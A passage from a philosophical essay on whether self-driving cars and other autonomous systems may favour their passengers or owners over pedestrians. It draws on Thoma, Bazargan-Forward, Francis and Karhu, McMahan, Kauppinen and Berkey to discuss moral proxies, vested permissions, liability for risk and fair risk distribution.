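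A more radical view is that a machine has no moral position of its own, partial or impartial. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, claim that the autonomous systems we can build today have neither special obligations nor agent-relative permissions. Nothing can make such systems better or worse off, and they are not responsible for what they do. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it made sense to say that a toaster ought to toast bread, but this means only that a toaster is defective if it doesn't. In that sense an autonomous weapon "ought" to fire on an authorised order even if the target is an innocent civilian. The moral questions are therefore about the people who program and deploy the machine.

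A machine's lack of relationships does not mean it has to be impartial. If a car cannot owe anything to a family member, it cannot owe fairness to a stranger either. A lifejacket keeps only its wearer afloat, and people do not usually call it biased. Whether a car may similarly favour its passengers depends on whose purposes it serves and what those people may do to others.

### For whom the machine acts

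The Andersons imagine a robot in an assisted-living home. Two residents want the television remote, and the robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. That is fair if the robot works for the home. If you had bought the robot yourself to help you in your old age, you might reasonably question why it gave the remote to your neighbour.

A moral proxy is an agent or device that decides on someone else's behalf. It is often unclear whose, and Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. She distinguishes low-level agents, such as a car's owner, who would have faced the choice themselves if the machine did not exist, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who can control many machines at once. Whom the machine represents affects how the decision should be described, because an owner thinks about one crash, while a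 regulator thinks about what will happen if thousands of cars respond in the same way.

Thoma uses examples about risk to show that the difference matters. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many of us would choose the first, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. If someone has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way, the certain option saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain option then begins to look unreasonable.

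In her second example, a car has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a collision that kills two people in another vehicle if it changes lanes. Its own passenger is safe either way. A careful driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people, even though the expected number of deaths is higher, at 0.003 compared with 0.002. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200, with about a 0.7 per cent chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

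Neither example involves favouring anyone, but the same thing happens with partiality. A mother considering a single crash may think she is entitled to protect her child even if this does some harm to a stranger. A regulator considering a hundred independent repetitions of the standard case sees only about a 1 per cent chance that going straight on would kill fewer people than hitting the barrier.

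However, the two kinds of case differ in what people want. Thoma's cautious rescuer and her regulator both want to save lives, and over many repetitions they can see which policy saves more. The mother wants this particular child to live, and no number of repetitions will show her that she was wrong to want that. The total number of lives saved is therefore a good argument against her only if she accepts that the decision belongs to someone responsible for everyone.

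Thoma thinks that each answer to the moral proxy problem has drawbacks. If cars act for their owners, total harm will almost certainly be higher than it need be, and regulators will have to accept that. If cars act for designers and regulators, companies and governments gain control over choices that individuals used to make, and owners have to live with the memory of crashes in which their car did something they would never have chosen. Treating the car as a proxy for everybody does not help, because the best manoeuvre can differ between the two perspectives. It also seems unfair to blame an owner for a manoeuvre that makes sense only as a policy for the whole fleet, or to blame a designer for the extra deaths caused by respecting owners' wishes.

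Jason Millar argues by analogy with medicine that the choice of whom a self-driving car protects belongs to its owner. A patient near the end of her life may want her implanted defibrillator switched off, and a design that settles the matter in advance takes that decision away from her. Millar then imagines Steve in a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips in front of it. The car can kill the child or swerve into the rock and kill Steve. If the manufacturer has programmed the car always to protect him, it may kill a child he would willingly have died to save. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the company guesses Steve's wishes correctly, because it has left him out of a decision about his own life.

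Thoma persuasively replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, so calling a mandatory setting paternalistic assumes what Millar has to prove. Millar would let Steve decide because Steve's life is at risk, but so is the child's. A patient may refuse a transplant, but she may not tell the surgeon to take a kidney from a stranger. The medical comparison therefore supports Steve's right to choose the rock much better than his right to choose the child. It also suggests that owners should have little say when they are not in the car. Someone who decides for an unconscious patient should follow the patient's wishes, not her own. Similarly, an owner who has lent her car to a friend has no better claim to decide how much danger he should accept, even if adjustable ethics settings let her do so.

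Thoma finds an argument from neutrality more promising. Where reasonable people disagree, a government can avoid taking sides by leaving certain decisions to individuals. This works well for religion, since one person's beliefs need not harm anyone else, and it may work for some attitudes to risk. It is less convincing for a setting that only moves danger from one person to another.

### Vesting a permission in someone else

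Even if the owner is the person the car should act for, it is unclear whether anyone else can use her permission to favour herself. Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that they can, and he calls the transfer vesting. In his example, you and two strangers are drowning, and you can save either yourself or both of them. Most people think you may save yourself. Now suppose you can't save yourself, but a woman on the bank has a rope and can pull out either you or the two strangers, who are clinging together. She doesn't know any of you, so she should presumably save the two. But if you can vest your permission in her, she may save you instead.

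The sceptic, as Bazargan-Forward presents him, says that an agent-relative permission by its nature cannot pass to someone else. Yours allows you to give extra weight to your own life, and nobody can remove that reference to you. The woman on the bank is in no danger, so your permission gives her no reason to do anything.

The sceptic can't easily be answered by having the woman with the rope promise to save you, because a promise does not normally make a wrong act permissible. If she ought to save the two, she ought not to have promised to let them drown, and you can't hold her to that promise. If such promises did work, a gambler who had bet on your survival could obtain an equally binding one from her, although he has no special permission concerning your life. Vesting is supposed to work differently because it draws on a permission that you already have, so it should have the same limits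 as that permission. If you would have to give up your own life to save a thousand strangers, the woman with the rope would also have to let you drown to save them.

Bazargan-Forward defends vesting by appeal to the structure of rights in general, which an ordinary property right can illustrate. Suppose you have a right that strangers keep out of your garden. This involves a demand that they keep out, conduct that satisfies the demand (walking round by the road), and a status that gives the demand its authority (your ownership of the garden). While you are abroad, your gardener can make the demand for you. He doesn't own the garden and couldn't make the demand on his own account, but strangers have to take it as seriously as if you had made it yourself. Similarly, the woman on the bank need not pretend that your life is hers. It has extra weight because it is yours, and she acts on that weight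 with your authority. If this defence works, the permission refers only to you, as the sceptic says, but someone else can still act on it for you.

He could reply that some permissions clearly don't transfer. If illness excuses me from a meeting, I can't pass the excuse to a healthy colleague. Your permission to save yourself may be more like the garden or more like this excuse, depending on why you have it. One explanation is that dying for strangers is too much to ask of anyone. In that case the permission looks like my excuse, since the woman with the rope loses nothing by saving the two. Another is that your life is yours and you have a special say over what happens to it, in which case she can act on your say. Vesting needs something like the second explanation, which is plausible, but not everyone who accepts a permission to save oneself accepts it for that reason.

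People often act through others. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells property through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. No one expects the agent to be impartial between the seller and the buyer. But Garcia-Godinez observes that philosophers have paid much less attention to when the principal and the proxy are responsible for what they do together. If the woman on the bank saves you instead of the strangers, their families will want to know whether to blame her or you, and a theory of vesting should provide an answer.

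Even if vesting is possible, the drowning case involves only a permission to forgo a greater good, whereas a car that drives on kills the pedestrian. Vesting passes on only the permission the owner already has, so it would justify passenger priority in the standard case only if she would be entitled to run someone over to save herself. Vesting is more useful in rescues. A drone carrying one lifejacket could drop it to its owner rather than to a stranger in the same danger, if the owner would have been entitled to keep the lifejacket for herself.

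Bazargan-Forward's account is also about the extra weight we may give to our own well-being, so extending it to family takes a further step. In some ways a parent's position is easier, because parents constantly fulfil their duties through other people, such as teachers, doctors and childminders. A mother who can't reach her son in the river surely may ask somebody else to pull him out, and she has a duty to do so. But her duty to her son does not reduce what the rescuer owes to the other children in the water, whose mothers may be asking for the same help.

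### From a human proxy to a device

Unlike a human rescuer, a car cannot accept or refuse a permission that someone vests in it. If Francis and Karhu are right that present systems have no permissions at all, a car cannot receive one, so vesting seems to fail.

Two other descriptions of what happens make the difficulty smaller than it looks. The simpler one treats the car as a tool. A drowning man who presses a button to summon a motorised lifebuoy is saving himself, and he doesn't need to explain how his right could pass to the lifebuoy. But a self-driving car is less like a lifebuoy the more it decides without its passenger. The other description treats the engineers and managers who write the program as the passenger's proxies. They are people, so they can accept a permission from a customer, but they do so years in advance, for someone they will never meet. Antti Kauppinen regards the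 programmer as a third party to the crash.

Either way, the owner has to have given the permission, because using it is optional and Steve might prefer to hit the rock. A company that sets *w* = 2 in every car without asking is using a permission that nobody has given it. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking, on the assumption that they would agree, but acting on that assumption benefits the patient and doesn't kill anyone else. Thoma mentions the principle that, when choosing for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes. This gives no guidance here, because the cautious choice for the passenger is reckless towards the pedestrian.

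When a device serves several people, their permissions can cancel out. If your own life counts double for you, the woman on the bank may save you rather than one stranger, and with two strangers the weights are level. But if the two strangers also vest their permissions in her, each of their lives counts double too. She then has to compare two with four, and she should save them. Vesting your permission helps you only if the others can't vest theirs. A town lifeguard is in this position from the start, because every swimmer has an equal claim on her, and so is a care home's robot. In a shared taxi, the passengers' permissions cancel out among themselves but would still all count against the pedestrian, who had no opportunity to vest anything in the car.

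### Judging the program instead of the act

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a machine may do whatever the right person could do in its place. Francis and Karhu call a version of this assumption the Reduction to Acts Thesis. Under this thesis, we may program an autonomous system to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly do it there. They count two situations as the same if the available acts have the same morally relevant effects.

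The thesis that we may program a car to do whatever an impartial human could permissibly do in the crash dilemma leaves out partiality. An impartial human has no child in the car, so her permissions cannot tell us what a mother's car may do. A defender of vesting would want to replace her with the owner, so that we may program a car to do whatever its owner could permissibly do. But Francis and Karhu's reasons for rejecting the thesis count equally against the owner's version. They argue that programming a machine is more like acquiring a disposition than like acting, and that it can be right to acquire a disposition to do something wrong.

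Their first argument is that other people may know about the program and change their behaviour. For example, a police force might replace its hostage negotiators with robots and announce that the robots will respond to any kidnapping by immediately killing both kidnappers and hostages. If the announcement prevented all kidnappings, it might be permissible to program the robots this way, but it would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during a real kidnapping.

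Some pedestrians might also step out more readily if they knew that every car would hit a wall to avoid them, and some might take more care if they knew that cars favoured passengers. A defender of passenger priority could appeal to this effect, but she would need evidence that it was real and large. The comparison with kidnappers is also uncomfortable, because kidnappers choose to commit a crime, while a small child who runs after a ball probably doesn't know how the car is programmed.

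Francis and Karhu base the second argument on programmers' ignorance of who will gain and who will lose. They are unconvinced by a different suggestion, from Talbot and colleagues, that a programmer may ignore some moral constraints because the car will so rarely face a situation in which they matter. If a company sells 100,000 cars and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing such a situation, the chance that none of them will is only about 0.0045 per cent.

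In the Medical Robot case, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious and have the same disease. Their blood types are A, B and AB. The disease will develop into the same form in all three patients, with an equal chance of that form being A, B or AB, and will kill everyone except the patient whose blood type matches it. A robot can then give a drug to all of them or to none. The drug saves the two patients who would otherwise die but kills the one who would have survived.

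If a doctor already knows that the disease has taken the A form, giving the drug means killing Ali, who would have lived, to save the other two. Most people think this is wrong. But suppose someone has to program the robot irrevocably, before anyone knows which form will develop. Each patient has a 2/3 chance of dying without the drug and a 1/3 chance with it. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot to give the drug is permissible, even though the robot will then do something that a doctor who knows the form may not do.

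Suppose Ali's father writes the program and favours Ali by adding an exception, so that the robot gives the drug unless it would kill Ali.

| Program | Ali's risk | Bianca's risk | Annabelle's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Always give the drug | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Give it unless it would kill Ali | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Give it unless it would kill any of the three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

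With the exception, Ali is certain to live, and the other two are as likely to die as they would be without the drug. His father could say that he has harmed nobody and has only refused to risk his son's life to help them, which is the easiest kind of partiality to defend. That might be enough if he owned the robot. If the hospital owns it, Bianca's and Annabelle's parents can ask for the same exception. If they get it, the robot never gives the drug, and each child again has a 2/3 chance of dying.

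Francis and Karhu consider a principle that threatens their conclusion. If you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. Giving the drug would be wrong whichever form the disease took, so it seems to be wrong already. They answer by dividing the treatment into three separate drugs, one for each patient. Giving Ali his own drug cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so they think it permissible, just as surgery with a 1/3 chance of killing him would be permissible if he otherwise had a 2/3 chance of dying of cancer. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle, and giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the single one. This is persuasive, though it depends on each patient benefiting from their own drug. In a crash, steering into the barrier does the passenger no good. He gains only from the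 policy, and only if he is sometimes a pedestrian too.

Another objection comes from Johann Frick, who holds that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, including the stages a machine carries out. Frick would therefore object when the robot kills Ali. Francis and Karhu reply that nobody is acting at that moment, so people need only justify programming and deploying the machine. That seems right if no one can intervene, but a nurse who can still switch the robot off has a decision to make, and she knows it is about to kill a healthy patient. Francis and Karhu suggest restricting their claim to programs that no one can override, or treating the program like a fair lottery, whose result people should respect even if they would not have chosen it directly.

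The argument from ignorance mostly counts against passenger priority, because Harsanyi's test, in which a person is equally likely to be in either position, favours steering into the barrier. We might forgive a mother at the wheel who could not bring herself to steer her daughter into a wall, and even think that she had a right not to. But this would not show that she may have a car programmed to drive on, because the people who write the program can offer everyone a lower risk by adopting the barrier rule. Family priority is even harder to defend, because the programmer can name in advance the person it protects.

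### Loyalty to customers

A company might have a reason to favour its passengers that does not depend on anyone giving it permission. Doctors and lawyers owe loyalty to their patients and clients, and perhaps a carrier or car maker owes something similar to the people who rely on it. This special obligation would come with the company's role, so it could cover passengers whom nobody at the company knows.

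Professional loyalty mainly means putting the client's interests before one's own. A surgeon should not recommend a needless operation for the fee, and a lawyer should not sell a client's secrets. A loyal taxi company would replace worn brakes promptly, tell passengers about software faults and avoid sending them by a more dangerous road to save electricity. These duties cost the company money, but they don't require a passenger weight above 1, because they put the passenger's safety ahead of the company's profits, not ahead of a pedestrian's life.

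Lawyers sometimes act against other people's interests, and the usual justification is that the other side has a lawyer too, but a pedestrian has no car acting for her. Even with an opposing lawyer to check them, lawyers may not bribe witnesses or destroy evidence for a client. A doctor may spend an hour with one patient while others wait, but she may not take blood from an unwilling visitor, however badly her patient needs it. In both professions, loyalty entitles clients or patients to more of the professional's time and effort, but gives the professional very little permission to injure outsiders.

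Francis and Karhu test this limit with a road example from Mogensen and MacAskill. A community fits its ambulances with an automatic braking system that won't let them stop for a pedestrian in their path if stopping would cause a greater number of patients on board to die. This seems wrong even though the patients are in the ambulance service's care, they outnumber the pedestrian, and the arrangement might reduce everyone's risk in advance. A taxi company that owes a healthy passenger a ride to the airport can hardly have more right to favour its passenger than the ambulance service has to favour its patients.

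The company can answer that the ambulance patients would die of their illnesses if it stopped, whereas a car that hits the barrier injures a passenger who trusted it. That harm is a betrayal as well as an injury, and a carrier might reasonably give it a little extra weight. With *w* = 1.1, the car would protect a passenger with a 0.30 chance of dying over a pedestrian with a 0.32 chance, since the passenger's weighted figure is 0.33. It would still hit the barrier in the standard case, where the threshold for protecting the passenger is 1.5. Loyalty may justify favouring the passenger in near-ties like the first case, but it is hard to see how it could justify much more.

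A manufacturer has a weaker claim than a carrier to favour passengers. It sells the car and often never deals with the person riding in it. It also has customers on both sides of many crashes. If one customer's daughter runs in front of another customer's car, the manufacturer cannot decide whom to protect by appealing to loyalty to its buyers. A law firm can avoid such a conflict by declining to represent both parties to a dispute, but a company with a million cars on the road cannot keep its customers apart.

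Loyalty is easier to defend in an AI assistant that carries out errands for a single user. Thoma's examples of artificial agents include ones that trade in financial markets, and a trading agent that gave equal weight to the profits of everyone it traded with would be useless to its owner. Such assistants mostly compete for money or time, and the people on the other side can often have assistants of their own. Their loyalty has the same limit as that of lawyers and doctors. If a father asks his assistant to find his son an early appointment with a surgeon, it may check for cancellations all night, but it may not cancel another child's appointment to create one. Developers also have to decide what happens when a landlord and a tenant negotiate through assistants that run on the same model, and they can do this in their written rules.

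A household robot would face smaller versions of the same problem every day. The Andersons describe an imaginary care-home robot, EthEl, that stops running errands when a resident in distress asks it to fetch a nurse. If one resident owned EthEl, the robot could properly bring that resident tea before serving anyone else, but it should still stop to fetch a nurse for another resident in distress.

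## Who created the risk, and who should bear it

In the standard case, the passenger could have avoided creating the danger by walking, and the pedestrian never agreed to be put at risk. Impartial theories focus on how likely each person is to die, and partial theories focus on relationships, but both mostly treat the crash as bad luck for everyone in it. Some philosophers think that a person who chooses to ride helps to create the danger and should therefore bear more of it than a bystander. If they are right, *w* should be below 1, and even an impartial car gives its passengers' safety too much weight.

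### The conscientious driver

The argument comes from the ethics of self-defence. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan describes a man who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. In a freak accident, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows it up with a device she is carrying. McMahan thinks she would not wrong the driver by doing so. The driver is liable to harm, which means that, through a choice he is responsible for, he has lost the right not to be harmed in a certain way. Someone can be liable without deserving blame. If the driver deserved to die, there would be a reason to kill him even if nobody else were at risk, but liability matters only when harm has to fall on someone.

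McMahan holds the driver liable because he voluntarily did something that he knew carried a tiny risk to others, and the harm occurred. A man whom a villain pushes off a cliff towards someone below is not liable, because he isn't acting at all. A man who presses a button on his phone without knowing that a villain has wired it to a bomb acts voluntarily, but he isn't liable either, because pressing a button on a phone doesn't normally endanger anyone. The driver could have prevented the crash by staying at home, but that isn't enough to make him liable, since the pedestrian could have stayed at home too.

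McMahan admits that this difference between the driver and the pedestrian is fairly slight. It decides his example because the harm can't be divided, and he thinks it fairer for the driver to bear all of it than for the pedestrian to. Liability also comes in degrees. If the pedestrian could save herself in a way that left both of them with minor injuries, she might have to accept hers instead of killing the driver. So the example supports using a slight difference to decide between two equal risks, but it is less clear that the difference should count when the driver's risk is much greater than the pedestrian's.

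### From self-defence to accidents

Antti Kauppinen applies the idea to crashes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020). In his case Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She can't brake in time and can only avoid them by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she should not hit Sven, even to save three people, because they gambled with their safety and Sven should not have to bear the consequences. The three are not a threat to Sven, so this is no longer a matter of self-defence.

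In Lost Runners, three men are running a marathon on a route that they rightly believe is closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them the wrong way, and they jump over a barrier in front of Billy's car. Billy's only alternative is to steer towards Ned, who is on his way back from lunch. The runners caused the danger, just as Tom, Dick and Harry did, but they could not have known it. Kauppinen concludes that they and Ned have equally strong rights, and that Billy should hit Ned instead of the three runners.

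Kauppinen explains the contrast with two principles. Under the first, on liability to accidental harm, a person is liable in an unavoidable accident if and only if she is at least minimally responsible for creating a situation in which someone must bear a risk, and the risk can be shifted to her. To be minimally responsible, she must have acted voluntarily, had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and been able to know that her action carried a non-negligible risk of leading to such a situation. The second principle, required risk-shifting, is a presumption that people must, when they can, shift risk from those who are not liable to those who are, and must not shift it the other way. Ideally, the shift reflects how liable each person is. When no party is more liable than another, Kauppinen would minimise harm but leave out harms too small to compete with a serious one, so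 he would not permanently damage a cyclist's arm to save a thousand parked cars.

Kauppinen suggests that Scanlon's contractualism supports these principles. Anyone can object to a rule that directs danger at them, but the objection is weaker if they could easily have avoided creating the danger. He also sketches a rule consequentialist defence of the principles, arguing that people would have less reason to be careful if others always suffered the consequences of their carelessness.

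He allows an exception for special obligations. You might not have to shift a risk onto your own child, he writes, even if the child is liable. This releases a parent from a duty to turn danger towards her child, but it doesn't establish that she may turn danger away from her child and towards an innocent stranger.

### What a driver may do and a programmer may not

Kauppinen next gives McMahan's driver a choice. Sherry is a careful driver on her way to lunch when her car goes out of control and heads for Peter, who is sunbathing in a park. She can hit him or steer into a ravine, which would probably kill her. Because she is slightly liable and Peter isn't, required risk-shifting implies that she should choose the ravine. Kauppinen leaves open whether she has to. He thinks a prerogative like Scheffler's might permit her to let the car run on, though not to steer it towards Peter. A neutral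 stranger with a remote control would have no such prerogative and would have to send the car into the ravine.

In his last case the car drives itself. Jerry's well-maintained car careers off the road towards Janey, another sunbather, and its computer finds that it can only hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry. Either way, someone will probably die. Kauppinen argues in seven steps that the car should take the ravine:

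1. Even a careful user of a self-driving car is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that she knows, or should know, may put an innocent person at serious risk, provided that she had reasonable alternatives.
2. Anyone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So if the risk comes about, even a careful user is liable, though only to a low degree.
4. A person sunbathing in a park is not liable to harm from traffic.
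5. If one of them must bear the risk, a third party who can direct it must direct it towards the liable person, unless something else, such as a special obligation or the threat of a catastrophe, matters more.
6. The programmer is, and should be, a third party to the user and the sunbather.
7. So the programmer must ensure that, by default, the car directs the risk, or the larger share of it, towards the user.

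The phrase "the larger share" matters because Jerry's liability is low. McMahan would have the driver and pedestrian share the harm if they could, but only one of them can be harmed here. Kauppinen points out that software can still divide the risk. For example, the car might take the ravine with a probability of 4/5 and hit Janey with a probability of 1/5. No passenger weight can produce this split, since with equal risks any *w* below 1 sends Jerry into the ravine every time.

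When the two risks are equal, the lottery doesn't change the expected number of deaths. In the standard case it raises the number, because the passenger would face a risk of 0.24 and the pedestrian 0.09, a total of 0.33 compared with 0.30 for always taking the barrier. Kauppinen offers the fractions only as an example. Shannon Brandt Ford, writing about self-defence, thinks a defender should share the burden or risk equally with someone who threatens her through no fault of his own, if this lets both survive. For Jerry, that would suggest even odds. But the idea applies only loosely to his case, since under any lottery one of them will probably die.

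Helen Frowe, who works on the ethics of killing, is stricter with passengers. In Quartz's *Should driverless cars kill their own passengers to save a pedestrian?*, she says that anyone who gets into a self-driving car is imposing the risk. If all the passengers are adults, she thinks the car should sacrifice them rather than hit one pedestrian, unless it is carrying "more than ten, maybe a busload". If ten adult passengers don't outweigh one pedestrian, *w* is at most 0.1. A German ethics commission took a related position in 2017 on people who play no part in creating traffic risks.

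### Is the passenger just unlucky?

Anyone who finds the conclusion too harsh will probably object that Jerry isn't responsible for anything, since he wasn't driving and millions of other people used the same kind of car that day without hurting anybody. Kauppinen attributes this objection to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), who write in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that a user whose car crashes "was simply unlucky". He replies that bad luck may show that Jerry isn't to blame, but that liability doesn't require blame. He also compares Jerry to a manager, who shares responsibility for what his staff do.

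The reply is fair, but it leaves out half of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument. They reject holding one user personally responsible for a crash that could have happened to any user. But they argue that all users together should pay for the damage, because everyone who uses such a car knowingly takes part in a practice that endangers others. Users could pay through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend partly on distance travelled.

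Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that users share the financial cost of crashes. A death can't be divided this way, but the risk of one can. If every car is set to drive into the ravine to spare a sunbather, each user accepts the same tiny chance of death before setting out, without knowing who will die. This is the closest a crash rule can come to an insurance premium. Their idea of shared responsibility therefore fits Kauppinen's conclusion better than either side of this exchange suggests.

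Kauppinen argues that he is not asking too much of users, because the risk is so small when they accept it. People may mind this less than one would expect. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

### Passengers who did not choose

Most of the argument depends on passengers having chosen to be in the car, but some haven't, such as a four-year-old on the way to nursery or an unconscious patient in an automated ambulance. McMahan (2018) describes the view that someone who threatens another without being responsible for it keeps the right not to be killed, just as an innocent bystander does. On this view, a child passenger has the same right not to be killed as a child in front of the car.

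Suppose a mother sends her daughter to school alone in the family car. The mother is the responsible person, but she is at home, so the car can't shift the risk to her. Kauppinen's principles then single out nobody the car could put at risk, and it should minimise harm, as it would with *w* = 1. In the standard case, it takes the barrier. If the risks are swapped, so that the girl faces 0.45 and the pedestrian 0.30, it drives on, whereas it would have reason to take the barrier if the mother were on board alone. If mother and daughter ride together, the mother is more liable but both face the same danger, so the car can't give her a larger share of the risk without giving it to the girl as well.

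Frowe agrees that children in the car aren't responsible for the risk, but she still thinks it wrong to kill one pedestrian to save two of them. She thinks killing the pedestrian becomes easier to justify as the number of children grows. Responsibility can't explain why it would be wrong, since the children are as innocent as the pedestrian. She appeals to our strict duty not to kill people, but we owe that duty to the children in the car as well.

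Other passengers choose to travel but have no decent alternative. A blind man who lives ten miles from a hospital and has no bus may need the car to get to his appointment. Kauppinen's conditions excuse him if it would be unreasonable to expect him to go without treatment. Kauppinen also thinks that a driver taking a heart attack victim to hospital is plausibly not liable at all. McMahan is more doubtful. He asks whether, if an ambulance driver's purpose protects him, the same is true of someone taking a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet, or a paper on liability to a philosophy conference, and he finds no principled place to draw the line. Treating liability as a matter of degree would soften the problem, but the car would still need each passenger's reason for travelling, and passengers could easily lie about it.

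These exceptions may cover a large share of ordinary trips. Most adult passengers in a town with good trams have an alternative, but few in a remote village do. Holding all adult passengers liable would therefore be unfair to some of them, and checking each passenger's reasons would hardly be workable. That is a good reason to keep any reduction in *w* small.

### Careless pedestrians

The same principles can also count against the person in the road. If three people jump out in front of Jerry's car and the only alternative is to drive into a ravine, everyone involved is liable to some degree, but the three are much more liable than Jerry. The car should presumably drive on. It should not if the three are small children or are running from a gunman. To tell these cases apart, a car would have to determine what the pedestrians knew and what else they could have done. A human driver might recognise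 drunken students at a glance, but present cars can't reliably tell even a pedestrian's age.

Kauppinen concludes from this that automation will probably reduce the number of deaths but will not necessarily save the right people. One compromise he considers is for people to take control wherever collisions with pedestrians are likely and a driver needs to read their behaviour. The driver would then be in control before any emergency, instead of taking over at the last second. He admits that this would probably cause more accidents overall. The compromise does not seem worth the extra accidents, because a driver with half a second to react will seldom know whether a runner is drunk, lost or terrified, and Ricky knows only because Kauppinen stipulates it.

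A simpler approach is to use a rough sign of carelessness, such as crossing against a red light. But children and people who see too poorly to make out the signal also do this. Without better evidence, it seems safer for a car to assume that people in the road are innocent. When that assumption is wrong, passengers bear the harm. Quartz raises the extreme possibility of a pedestrian who steps out to make a car swerve and kill its passenger.

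### Can vesting rescue the passenger?

A user might accept these points about liability but still deny that the programmer is a third party. If vesting works, a programmer who sets the car's response on Jerry's behalf can act on Jerry's permission to save himself. She is then in Sherry's position rather than that of the stranger with the remote control.

Kauppinen considers a version of this objection, on which users should choose their own crash settings. He would let them choose to sacrifice themselves but not to guarantee their own survival, because guaranteeing it would require permission to do harm, which he doubts anyone has. Sherry may at most let her car continue towards Peter, so vesting can't give Jerry's car permission to do more.

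It probably can't give the car even that much. Kauppinen excuses Sherry because morality would demand too much if she had to drive herself into a ravine, but a user who accepts a remote risk in advance isn't asked to do anything so hard. Someone could resist this argument by holding that Jerry's permission comes from a special say over his own life, not from hardship, but they would then have to explain why his say extends to Janey's life.

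A carrier has a better argument against Kauppinen's assumption that the programmer owes nothing special to either person. A taxi company, for example, owes something to the passenger it has agreed to carry, and Kauppinen's exception for special obligations allows for this. Since the passenger's liability is low, even a modest duty of loyalty might offset it and bring *w* back to about 1.

### Who can afford to be safe

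Questions of liability concern the people in a single crash, but a crash rule also distributes danger between groups. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Brian Berkey considers the years when self-driving cars share the road with cars that people drive, and who will ride in each. He proposes a principle he calls Fair Risk Distribution. Firms should program their cars so that, as far as possible, everyone whom motor vehicles might harm bears an equal share of the risk, unless there is a morally compelling reason to depart from equality. Reducing total harm is such a reason, and it takes priority when the two conflict. He thinks they seldom will, because people can't usually predict which side of a crash they will be on, so cars that minimise total harm will also tend to equalise the risk each person faces before any crash occurs.

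In his Cliffside Road case, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves round an animal into the path of a self-driving car carrying one person. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 per cent chance of losing control and taking everyone over the cliff. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has about a 10 per cent chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50 per cent chance of serious injury. The bus then has a 99 per cent chance of continuing safely.

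Staying in lane would cause about 27.9 expected deaths, compared with 0.10 for the car's occupant at the wall and at most 0.31 on the bus. Counting only deaths, the car would stay in its lane only if *w* were about 275 or more. The case is therefore a powerful objection to cars that protect their occupants no matter how many others die, but not to a car with *w* = 2, which would also hit the wall.

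Another of his cases, Country Road, shows how a car can cause deaths without being part of the crash. A small car carrying two people has stopped across a lane, and a self-driving SUV can't brake in time. If the SUV goes straight on, it will almost certainly kill one of them. If it swerves into a concrete wall, its occupant has a 30 per cent chance of serious injury and a 2 per cent chance of dying, and nobody else is hurt. It can also cut across the opposite lane to the far shoulder, where the SUV may well escape damage and its occupant faces only a 10 per cent chance of a minor injury. But this will probably make an oncoming truck swerve. There is a 70 per cent chance that the truck hits the stopped car and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance that both people in it die. This option is the safest for the SUV's occupant but has the highest expected number of deaths, about 1.26.

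Berkey expects the people in self-driving cars to be richer than the people they endanger, at least for a while. In his hypothetical example, cars that favour their occupants have 70 per cent fewer accidents than ordinary cars, and when the two kinds collide, the people in ordinary cars die five times as often. If the people in the safer cars mostly earn six-figure salaries and the others earn less than average, he thinks the inequality is plainly unacceptable, provided that different programming could have reduced it without causing more harm overall. He acknowledges that cheap shared rides would weaken this argument.

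He also concedes that if self-driving cars cost no more than ordinary ones, people who kept driving themselves would be choosing to impose extra risk on others, perhaps because they enjoy driving. Users of the safer cars could then fairly claim some priority over them. This is close to Kauppinen's reasoning, except that the human driver is now the one who chose the more dangerous activity. The argument gives passengers no priority over pedestrians, who endanger others less than any car does. Berkey thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants from very serious harm.

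### The SUV and the first firm to sell priority

Firms already sell large SUVs that protect the people inside and are more dangerous to everyone else, and hardly anyone accuses them of wrongdoing. A critic may say that if Fair Risk Distribution condemns these firms, that counts against the principle. Berkey replies that we should be more troubled by SUVs than we are. We are used to thinking that a safer product is a better one, because making a product such as a toaster safer doesn't endanger anyone else. We also notice that if one firm stopped making SUVs, its customers would buy them elsewhere. Crash records are needed to establish how much extra danger heavy vehicles create, but the moral point is sound. Our tolerance of SUVs is a weak argument for selling autonomous cars that also protect their passengers by endangering others.

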